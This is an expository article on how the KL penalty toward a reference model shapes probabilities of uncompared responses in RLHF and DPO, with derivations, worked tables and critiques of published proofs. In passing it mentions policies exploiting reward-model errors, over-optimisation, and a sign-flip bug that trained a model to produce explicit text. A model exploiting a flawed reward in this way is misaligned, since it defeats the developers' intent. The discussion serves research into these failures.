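# Reference-policy regularisation and unobserved responses in preference-based fine-tuning

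## What preference data leaves unobserved, and what the reference model supplies

Preference-based fine-tuning comes late in the training of a large language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to imitate good example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect judgements about which of several answers people prefer, then adjust the model to produce the preferred kind more often. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT and Anthropic for Claude.

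Preference data covers only a few answers per prompt, but fine-tuning changes the probability of every answer the model could give, most of which nobody has compared. How the probabilities of those uncompared answers change depends heavily on a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a fixed earlier copy of the model.

### Comparisons and the scores fitted to them

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the successive tokens' probabilities. Much of the theory ignores these steps and treats the whole text as one choice. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this a reasonable simplification because the only "state" at each step is the text so far, and each new token simply extends it. In this theory, the model is a *policy*, written π, that assigns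 a probability π(y) to every possible *response* y to a given prompt.

The raw material is the *preference pair*: two responses to one prompt, with a mark on the one that a judge preferred. To turn pairs into numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

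where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The formula leaves no room for people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A *reward model* is a neural network, usually built from the language model itself, that developers train to output such scores. They do so by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs.

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. It also has no term for responses outside the compared pairs. The network still outputs a score for any text it receives, but its scores for responses that nobody compared are extrapolations.

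Preference data covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to write summaries of up to 75 tokens. For any article, there are 50,257⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁵², possible strings of full length. For each summarisation task, they collected at most 60,000 human choices, each among four summaries, so people saw no more than 240,000 summaries across all the articles.

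Nearly all of those 10³⁵² strings are gibberish, so the raw count is a poor guide to how many sensible summaries went unjudged. A more useful figure from the same paper is the roughly 2 million responses that the policy wrote during reinforcement learning, most of which no human had judged. The usual data format has not become more detailed per prompt since then. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines preference data as triplets of one prompt, one preferred response and one rejected response. Every other possible response to that prompt is an *unobserved response*.

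### Unobserved responses and unfamiliar prompts

Many papers call such responses "out-of-distribution", a label also used for something quite different. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) apply it to responses missing from the preference data, even when the prompt is familiar. Their toy experiment has eight prompts and eight responses. Every prompt has some comparisons, but these cover only some of the responses. They attribute the resulting errors to narrow *coverage*, meaning that the compared responses poorly represent what a trained policy might produce.

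Other work deals with unfamiliar prompts rather than unfamiliar responses. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) studies models that learned to add numbers up to a fixed length, and its "out of distribution" exploration seems to mean exploration on problems with longer numbers.

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which covers learning from a fixed log of past behaviour without further trials, separates out-of-distribution *states* (situations missing from the log) from out-of-distribution *actions* (choices missing from it). In the algorithms it discusses, unfamiliar states cause trouble when the policy is used but do not affect training, because training never evaluates anything at a state outside the log. Unfamiliar actions, however, damage training, because the algorithm has to estimate the value of whatever the new policy would do next. If the estimate for an untried action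 is far too high, the policy learns to take that action.

The tutorial is not about preference data, but its distinction between unfamiliar states and unobserved actions still applies if we treat prompts as states and responses as actions. An unfamiliar prompt mainly causes problems in deployment, while an unobserved response to a familiar prompt causes them during training, when the optimiser can sample the response, overestimate its reward and make it common.

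The penalty for diverging from the reference model works differently depending on whether a prompt appears in training. RLHF computes the penalty on the policy's own responses to the training prompts, so it applies directly to responses missing from the preference data. Xu and colleagues point out that these prompts don't need comparisons attached. On a prompt that never appears in training, the penalty has no direct effect, and the policy's behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

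"Out-of-distribution" can describe a response or a prompt, so the term is ambiguous unless it is clear which is meant. It is also a stronger term than "unobserved", because a response can be missing from the comparisons for its prompt and still be a close paraphrase of a response that is included.

### Two directions of divergence

The fixed earlier copy is the *reference model*, π_ref, and it is usually the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The standard measure of distance from it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

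Reverse KL: KL(π‖π_ref) = the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π.

Forward KL: KL(π_ref‖π) = the average of log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) over responses y drawn from π_ref.

The KL divergence is called "reverse" when the policy under training comes first and "forward" when the reference model does. Both are zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise, but they are sensitive to different departures from the reference model. If a policy gives half its probability to a single response that the reference model gives 1% of the time, and shrinks everything else in proportion, the reverse KL is about 1.6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and the forward KL about 0.64. If the reference probability of that response is one in a million instead, the reverse KL rises to about 6.2, while the forward KL rises only to 0.69. At a reference probability of zero,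 the reverse KL is infinite. Reverse KL therefore heavily penalises a policy for favouring responses the reference model almost never gives, while forward KL penalises it for dropping responses the reference model often gives.

Song and colleagues stress that the two directions of the KL also need different data. Estimating the reverse KL requires fresh samples from π throughout training, because π keeps changing. Estimating the forward KL requires samples only from π_ref, which stays fixed, so developers can generate them once and store them.

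### The objective and its solution

RLHF uses the reverse direction. For each training prompt it seeks the policy that maximises

J(π) = [the average of r(y) over y drawn from π] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the learned reward and β, a positive number, sets the price of moving away from the reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the objective in this form, along with the plainest reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. In practice the program usually adds the reward at the end of the response and spreads the penalty over the tokens, as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each.

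The best policy has an exact formula, and the derivation takes three lines. Write both averages as one sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −β·Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Divide it by its sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), and call the result π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

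Substituting gives J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled so that they sum to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from a rearrangement of this formula for π* and trains the policy on stored preference pairs without a separate reward model.

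A small example shows what the formula does to responses that nobody compared. In it, a prompt has only four possible responses. People compared A with B and preferred A. C is acceptable and D is harmful, but neither appears in any comparison. The reward model scores A at 1, B at −1, and both C and D at 0, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
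|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.615 |
| B (rejected) | 0.30 | −1 | 0.110 | 0.083 |
| C (acceptable, unobserved) | 0.39 | 0 | 0.390 | 0.294 |
| D (harmful, unobserved) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.0075 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 1.326, and dividing it by Z gives the last column. The optimal policy scores J = log Z ≈ 0.28. A policy identical to the reference model would score 0, and one that always answered A would score 1 − log(1/0.30) ≈ −0.20, because the penalty would exceed the reward.

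C and D both shrink by about a quarter, to make room for A, and the ratio between them stays at 39 to 1. That is no accident of the numbers. For any two responses,

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β),

and when the rewards are equal the last factor is 1, whatever the value of β. Halve β to 0.5 and A rises to 0.834 while C and D fall to 0.147 and 0.0038, still at 39 to 1. Wherever the reward does not distinguish between responses, the reference model alone settles their relative probability. D stays rare in this example although no judge ever marked it as harmful and the reward model scores it exactly as high as C. It stays rare because it was rare in the reference model.

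The result therefore depends on the quality of those reference probabilities, which come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, not from the comparisons. If the reference model had given D a probability of 0.39 and C a probability of 0.01, the optimum would have kept those odds too. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. It also remarks that the motivation for the penalty is not widely understood.

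The protection is limited, because reward models seldom give two different texts the same score. If the reward model mistakenly scored D above C by β·log 39, which is 3.66 when β = 1, the two would become equally likely. In practice, β is often much smaller than 1. Ziegler and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 for one summarisation task and 0.03 for the other, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's samples. A lead of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and by about 3 × 10¹⁴ at β = 0.03.

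Those factors are large, but the reference probabilities of whole texts also vary enormously. A difference of half a nat per token over 75 tokens amounts to a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶. Only a reference probability of exactly zero rules a response out completely, since no finite reward can raise it. Xu and colleagues use this in a three-response example, where the RLHF solution must give zero probability to the response that the reference model never produces. Language models in ordinary use give nearly every string a nonzero probability.

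The formula also describes an ideal policy that can set the probability of each response separately, whereas a real network adjusts all of them through shared parameters and trains for a limited number of steps. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap between the ideal and trained policies in a test where they knew the true reward, a classifier's rating of how positive a text was. They estimated the ideal policy, π*, by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training episodes, the trained policy still fell well short of π*, but longer training closed most of the gap.

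### Where the penalty came from

The penalty is older than RLHF. In control theory, *KL control* means maximising reward while penalising divergence from a prior policy. Two algorithms in that line of work used the policy from the previous round of training, or a uniform distribution over actions, as the prior. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a trained generative model instead. They trained a recurrent network on data, froze one copy, and used reinforcement learning to tune another towards the rules of music theory, with a KL penalty for diverging from the frozen copy. They also applied this method to strings that encode drug-like molecules.

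They made this change because they distrusted the reward. Hand-written rules about melody are incomplete, so they wanted the model to learn most of its behaviour from the data and use the reward only to correct certain faults. The change of prior matters a great deal for unobserved responses, because a model trained on melodies contains a lot of information about which of two equally rewarded melodies is better, while a uniform prior contains none.

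Researchers in offline reinforcement learning arrived at a similar remedy. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained a standard algorithm on fixed logs from a simulated hopping robot. In one condition, the learner received the same data as the agent collecting it but performed far worse. In another, it had a million steps of expert behaviour to learn from, but it soon drifted into actions the expert never took because it greatly overestimated their value. The researchers named this problem *extrapolation error*. An agent that can act in the world corrects such an estimate when it tries the action and gets a poor result, but an agent limited to a fixed log cannot. They therefore restricted the policy to actions resembling those in the log.

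Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) brought the two lines together in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They aimed to improve dialogue models from a fixed batch of human conversations, using signals such as the sentiment of people's replies. The models had 20,000 words to choose from at every step, so the batch left most choices untried. The researchers therefore penalised divergence from a pre-trained language model, reasoning that words likely under that model are realistic and likely to be in the batch. They reported better results than with an adaptation of Fujimoto's method. They preferred a pre-trained model to one fitted to the batch because a set of human conversations is small compared with the text available for pre-training. RLHF depends on the same advantage, since the reference model learned from far more than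 the comparisons and so carries information about responses that were not compared.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, generalised these methods into one framework that keeps the learned policy near the policy that produced the data. They found that simple versions did as well as elaborate ones. The 2020 tutorial gives the same exponential formula as above, with the data-producing policy in place of π_ref and an estimate of long-run value in place of r. According to *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policy constraints of this kind remain the most direct and widely adopted approach in the field, and their success depends crucially on setting the strength of the constraint properly.

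The tutorial also raises a good objection to KL as the measure. If the logged behaviour were uniformly random, the log would cover every action and there would be no unfamiliar actions to guard against, yet a KL penalty would still stop the policy from concentrating on the best action. A better constraint would keep the policy among well-supported actions and let it concentrate freely within them. The objection is weaker for a language model, which is very far from uniformly random, but the same problem appears on a small scale in the four-response example, where the optimal policy still gives B, which people rejected, 8% of the time.

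Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from the two papers by Jaques and her co-authors and made it part of RLHF. They said it keeps the policy's output varied and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is still valid. The penalty was also part of how they defined the style tasks. They asked people to judge only how cheerful or how vivid a continuation was, and deliberately relied on the penalty for departing from the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

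In one sample printed in the paper, a model trained on the positivity classifier with no penalty continued a sentence from a novel with "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output also produced gibberish. The second result is more informative, although it rests on a few printed samples. A bonus for variety amounts to a penalty for distance from the uniform distribution over all strings, so variety alone was evidently not enough, and producing coherent text required the information in the reference model.

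An accident in the same project showed that this information has little to do with good behaviour. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that labellers would rate lowest. The same error also flipped a second sign, which kept the model's output close to natural language. Because the labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to continue every prompt, however innocent, with fluent, sexually explicit text.

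## The view that DPO carries the reference constraint within its loss

The DPO loss has no KL term, and DPO training never samples from the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) nonetheless claimed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF, including the KL penalty, and keeps the policy near the reference model just as RLHF does. Liu and colleagues take the same view in their survey, describing the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. The algebra behind the claim is correct, but there is dispute over how far the result holds with limited comparisons and finite networks.

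### From the RLHF optimum to a loss on pairs

RLHF uses the formula for π* in one direction: fit a reward, then look for the policy that the formula describes. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, so in practice nobody can compute it. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. Subtracting one response's reward from another's removes it:

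r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β·log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β·log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).

The last step is to put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, π. Write r̂(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the *implicit reward*, the score that the policy assigns to a response by making it more or less likely than the reference model does. The loss is then the average over preference pairs of

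−log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected)).

This is the ordinary reward-model loss, with r̂ in place of a separate network's score. In the earlier four-response example, where β was 1, the optimal policy raised the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.615 and cut that of B from 0.30 to 0.083. Their implicit rewards are therefore about 0.72 and −1.28. Both are lower than the reward model's scores of 1 and −1 by log Z, or 0.28, so the gap between them is still 2.

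Rafailov and colleagues proved that, if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, any reward function can be written in this form after adding a constant that depends only on the prompt. Adding this constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

There is a good case for this view. In RLHF, the reinforcement learning stage may stop short of the optimum, as it did for Ziegler and colleagues. DPO has no such stage, and whatever implicit reward training arrives at, the policy is already the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for that reward. The loss needs no KL term because the penalty already fixes the relation between the implicit reward and the policy's probabilities.

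Any policy with nonzero probabilities is optimal for its own implicit reward, even one far from the reference model. The algebra therefore keeps the policy close to that model only if the data keep the implicit reward within bounds.

### The gradient weight and β

For each pair, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

β·w·[∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)], where w = σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(preferred)).

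The bracketed term pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, and w scales the push. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and w is 0.5 for every pair. When the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 2, w is 0.12, and when it is higher by 5, w is below 0.01. If the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, w is 0.88. Pairs that the policy already separates well therefore contribute little to the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

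β determines how far the policy has to move before the push fades. A lead of 2 in implicit reward requires the log-odds between the two responses to shift by 2/β from their value in the reference model. That is 4 nats at β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, and 20 nats at their default of 0.1, a factor of about 485 million in the odds. A smaller β permits more movement, exactly as in RLHF.

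### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they could measure the reward and the distance from the reference model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on film reviews, gave it the first two to eight tokens of a review, and trained it to continue the review positively. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations from the fine-tuned model and formed all six possible pairs. A sentiment classifier picked the winner of each pair. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, they recorded the classifier's average score and the reverse KL every 100 steps.

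DPO achieved the highest score at every level of KL. It beat proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO received the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward. No policy can beat the optimum of the penalised objective at a given KL, so a PPO run that uses the true scores and still falls below DPO has not optimised well. That comparison is therefore evidence about PPO more than about equivalence.

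More important for the view, DPO raised the score while the KL stayed low, even though its loss has no KL term. But the conditions favoured DPO, because the task was narrow and both responses in every pair came from the reference model.

DPO also performed well on human preference data. With GPT-4 as judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

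Rafailov and colleagues then tested the Reddit-trained policies on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. When both models always chose the most likely next token, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time. With slightly random sampling, the figures were 31% and 23%. The researchers called this initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO, even though PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without comparisons.

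News articles are unfamiliar prompts, so the result depends on how the networks generalise from Reddit posts to news. The result doesn't measure how much probability either policy gives to summaries that nobody compared for the Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues left the wider question of generalisation open. They also wondered whether a slight late decline in their dialogue results was over-optimisation, in which true quality falls as the policy moves further from the reference model.

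### What equivalence requires

Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p = σ(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)), where r* is the true reward. With unlimited labels, y₁ wins a share p of them and y₂ wins the rest, so the pair contributes

−p·log σ(z) − (1 − p)·log σ(−z), where z = r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂).

This is smallest when σ(z) = p, which means z equals the true difference in reward. If the policy can achieve this for every compared pair, and chains of comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt, then r̂ matches r* up to a constant and the policy is π*.

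DPO reaches the RLHF optimum if human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network can express π*, and there are enough comparisons, with enough labels on each, to determine the reward of every response relative to the others. RLHF requires a reward model that can express r* and an optimiser that finds the best policy.

Taken literally, the comparison requirement cannot be met because there are too many possible texts. In the four-response example, labels on A and B fix the odds between those two, but what happens to C and D depends on how the model generalises, which is a separate dispute.

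### When the reference model disfavours the preferred response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition. They claim to prove that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum never favours the rejected response in any pair in the data. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 30%, the reward gap is 2, and β is 1. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of 1 to 30 by e², or about 7.4, which gives about 1 to 4, so it still favours the rejected response.

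The claim is wrong for noisy Bradley-Terry labels. In the example, people choose the preferred response 88% of the time, so the loss is smallest at z = 2. This puts the odds at about 1 to 4, the same as under RLHF. The best z doesn't depend on the reference odds, because z measures movement away from the reference model and the label frequencies alone determine how much movement minimises the loss.

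The proof goes wrong because it switches between two kinds of data. To show that their condition is sufficient, Yang and colleagues use Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood, which allows either response to win a label. To show that it is necessary, they shift the policy slightly further towards the preferred response and find that the loss falls, but they count only the labels that this response won. If z rises from 2 to 3 in the example, the loss on each of those labels falls from 0.127 to 0.049. But the loss on each of the other 12% of labels rises from 2.13 to 3.05, and the average loss rises from 0.365 to 0.406.

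If every pair has a single fixed label, the loss keeps falling as z grows, so no finite z minimises it. This holds for every pair, including those where the reference model already favours the preferred response, so the condition makes no difference in this case either. If a sufficiently flexible reward model were trained on the same labels, its scores for the two responses would also move apart without limit. Yang and colleagues' appendix gives DPO's optimum as infinite in one place and as equal to RLHF's in another, and each result is correct for a different kind of data.

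Fixed labels occur in practice, as in the 2023 sentiment experiment, where the classifier always picked the same winner for a pair. Real networks share parameters across many pairs and train for a limited time, so the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards stays finite, but the formula for π* then no longer gives its size.

Yang and colleagues' claim about slow learning is better supported. The weight w shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly. They measured the log-odds between preferred and rejected responses under Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a standard deviation of 46.7 nats. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 46.7 nats and β = 0.1, w falls from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.009 by the time the policy makes the two responses equally likely, so learning is very slow as it nears that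 point.

They also report that 45.5% of the pairs violate their condition, but this number is hard to interpret. Longer texts usually have lower total probability, so a reference model can "disfavour" a response merely because it is long. Their average reward gap, divided by β, is also only 0.20. At β = 0.1, that would mean people pick the better response about 50.5% of the time, so the scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

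In a more direct test, they deliberately made bad reference models by fine-tuning on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remainder. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own method, which adds a margin in favour of the preferred response, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. A bad reference model seems to hurt DPO, but they did not run RLHF from the same reference models, so the test can't show that it affects the two methods differently.

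### When the policy cannot express the optimum

The derivation also assumes that the policy can set each response's probability separately, which no real network can do. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) worked out what happens when this assumption fails.

Each policy the network can express has an implicit reward, and these rewards form a small subset of all possible reward functions. DPO picks the reward in this subset that best matches the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the subset contains the true reward, up to a constant, one policy fits every pair perfectly and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs people compared.

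Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. People usually prefer the first, so DPO increases θ, and the second response, which is the best, becomes less likely. With β = 10, the probabilities become about 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%, and the average true reward falls from 1 to about 0.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have decreased θ.

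Gopalan and colleagues use this example to argue that *global coverage*, which Song and colleagues had argued DPO needs, is not sufficient for it. Global coverage means that no policy in the class gives any response more than some fixed multiple of its probability under the reference model. Here the multiple is 3, because the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, but DPO still fails even with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation.

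The argument is sound, but the failure requires uneven numbers of each kind of comparison as well as a rigid policy. In this example, if the other two kinds are equally common, DPO moves the wrong way only when comparisons of the first and third responses are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, which samples both responses from the reference model, would produce equal numbers of each kind, and DPO would then move the right way. Public preference datasets often contain responses from some other model, so developers who use them can't assume the numbers will be equal.

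Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each stored response an extra adjustable score so that the policy doesn't have to fit all the labels by itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. This large gain fits their account, but the extra scores also change how much each pair affects the policy during training, so the experiment doesn't isolate misspecification as the cause.

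RLHF can also suffer if its reward model is too limited a network. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared the policies that RLHF and DPO produce with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They judged each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
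| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well, sometimes better | Either can win |

When the policy model is too limited but the reward model is not, RLHF can learn the true reward and then search for the best policy the network can express. DPO searches for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the preference labels, and this may not be the best policy. Shi and colleagues also constructed a case where sampling new pairs during DPO training does not close the gap with RLHF.

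They expect the policy to be the more common bottleneck because it is more complicated to learn. A reward model has to score only finished texts. A policy chooses one token at a time, so the probability it gives an early token has to reflect the rewards of all the possible continuations and how likely the reference model is to produce them.

DPO can also need more data than training a reward model, even when both networks are large enough. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which the first token's reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n, and DPO's in proportion to d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, DPO's figure is about 14 times the reward model's, ignoring constants. The better rate requires an estimator designed to take advantage of there being few relevant features, so ordinary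 reward-model training may not achieve it.

Their experiments with GPT-2 large, in which a harmlessness model supplied the true reward, agreed with the table. RLHF did better with a perfect reward model and half of the policy's layers frozen, while DPO with fresh pairs did better with a weak reward model and a fully trainable policy. They also cite larger comparisons from 2024, including one by Xu and colleagues, in which RLHF with a good reward signal beat DPO.

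Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's win in the 2023 sentiment experiment to a weak reward model. That can't be the full explanation, because DPO also beat PPO when PPO had the classifier's own scores.

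## The view that the DPO loss leaves unobserved responses undetermined

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives to the two responses in each pair. Several groups have argued that this dependence is not enough to keep the policy near the reference model. Many policies share the lowest possible loss, and some of them give most of their probability to responses that nobody compared. On this view, DPO's derivation includes the KL penalty, but training on the preference data enforces it only within the compared pairs.

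### Policies with equal loss

In the four-response example, people compared only A and B, and the RLHF optimum at β = 1 makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B. Any other policy with the same ratio has the same DPO loss, whatever probabilities it assigns to C and D. The last column shows an extreme case.

| | Reference model | RLHF optimum | Another policy with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.30 | 0.615 | 0.0881 |
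| B (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.0119 |
| C (acceptable, unobserved) | 0.39 | 0.294 | 0 |
| D (harmful, unobserved) | 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.90 |
| Reverse KL from the reference, in nats | 0 | 0.25 | 3.9 |

If people choose A over B 88% of the time, both policies have the minimum average loss, 0.365, and an average gradient of zero. If training reached the second policy, it would stay there. DPO's algebra still holds for the second policy, since it is the exact KL-penalised optimum for its own implicit reward. That reward scores D about 5.7 above A, and no comparison contradicts this.

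Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) make the point in general form in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. They worked mainly on robotics, where people compare short stretches of behaviour, but they showed that DPO is a special case of their method. Rafailov, who was also the first author of the DPO paper, is therefore among those raising the objection.

The argument represents the log-probabilities of all N responses to a prompt as a vector, and each comparison as a row of a matrix X, with 1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. The loss depends only on the product of X and the vector. Any change to the log-probabilities that X multiplies to zero (a vector in the *null space* of X) therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the probability of an uncompared response can be adjusted so that the probabilities sum to one. With a single comparison, the loss determines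 only the difference between the two compared log-probabilities, which leaves N − 2 degrees of freedom after normalisation.

The smallest example from Hejna and colleagues has three actions. People compare only the first two and choose each equally often. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) then have the same loss. This is the hardest of the counterexamples to dismiss, because it does not require unanimous labels or responses that the reference model never gives. The loss is convex in the log-probabilities, but many policies minimise it. Hejna and colleagues used a loss without a reference model, which is equivalent to DPO with a uniform one. A different reference model changes which policies minimise the loss but does not narrow the set.

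*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this problem "likelihood underdetermination" and points out that the gradient weight does not depend on the absolute probabilities. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which is mainly about preferred responses becoming less probable during training, writes a family of losses as functions of the log-probability difference within a pair. The null-space argument applies to all of these losses.

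In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) define an accuracy measure that matches what DPO optimises. It measures how often the policy has made the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. They warn that both responses can lose probability while this accuracy improves. The policy that answers D 90% of the time gets the highest possible score because, although the probability of A fell from 0.30 to 0.088, that of B fell by a larger factor.

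### What the other counterexamples assume

Xu and colleagues compared the sets of policies that RLHF and DPO can produce from the same preference data. Their Theorem 4.1 states that every policy RLHF can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot produce some of the policies that minimise it. The first claim follows from the change of variables in DPO's derivation. The reward-model loss and the DPO loss have the same minimum, and an RLHF optimum achieves it because its reward model's scores carry over into its implicit reward.

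The second half of the argument uses an example with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for the first two responses, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is minimised whenever b = 0 and a > 0. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises the DPO loss. RLHF gives (1, 0, 0), because the penalty is infinite for any policy that gives the third response a positive probability.

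The two methods differ here only because the reference model gives the third response zero probability. Suppose it instead gives that response a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest evenly. With β = 1, a reward model that scored the third response 6.1 above the first would lead RLHF to make it nine times as likely as the first, just as in the DPO policy. That score doesn't affect how well the reward model fits the single comparison, because its loss has no term for the third response either. The theorem is correct, but the two sets of policies are the same when the reference model gives every response some probability and the reward model is unrestricted. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models can also overrate responses missing from the data. The comparisons alone don't determine how either method treats unobserved responses, so any advantage for RLHF has to come from something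 that restrains the reward model's scores or the policy's use of them.

Song and colleagues objected to earlier counterexamples of this kind because they used unanimous preferences, which imply unnatural, infinite differences in reward, and because they let DPO's implicit reward be wrong by any amount. They instead assumed that true rewards are bounded and that the implicit reward is almost right, with a mean squared error of at most ε over responses drawn from the reference model. They even assumed that training fixes the constant that pairwise comparisons can't identify.

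They state in Proposition 4.1 that, when global coverage fails, some policy meets these conditions and still scores minus infinity on the RLHF objective. The example again has three responses, and the reference model never gives the third. The policy's implicit reward is too low by √ε on each of the other two, so each gets exp(−√ε/β) times its optimal probability. The remaining probability goes to the third response, which makes the reverse KL infinite. With a reward error of only 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability.

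The infinite reverse KL has little relevance to language models, because they give nearly every string some probability. If the reference probability of the third response were e⁻¹⁰⁰, the 9.5% of probability that moved to it would add about 9.3 nats to the reverse KL. At β = 0.1, this is a large but finite penalty of about 0.93 in the objective.

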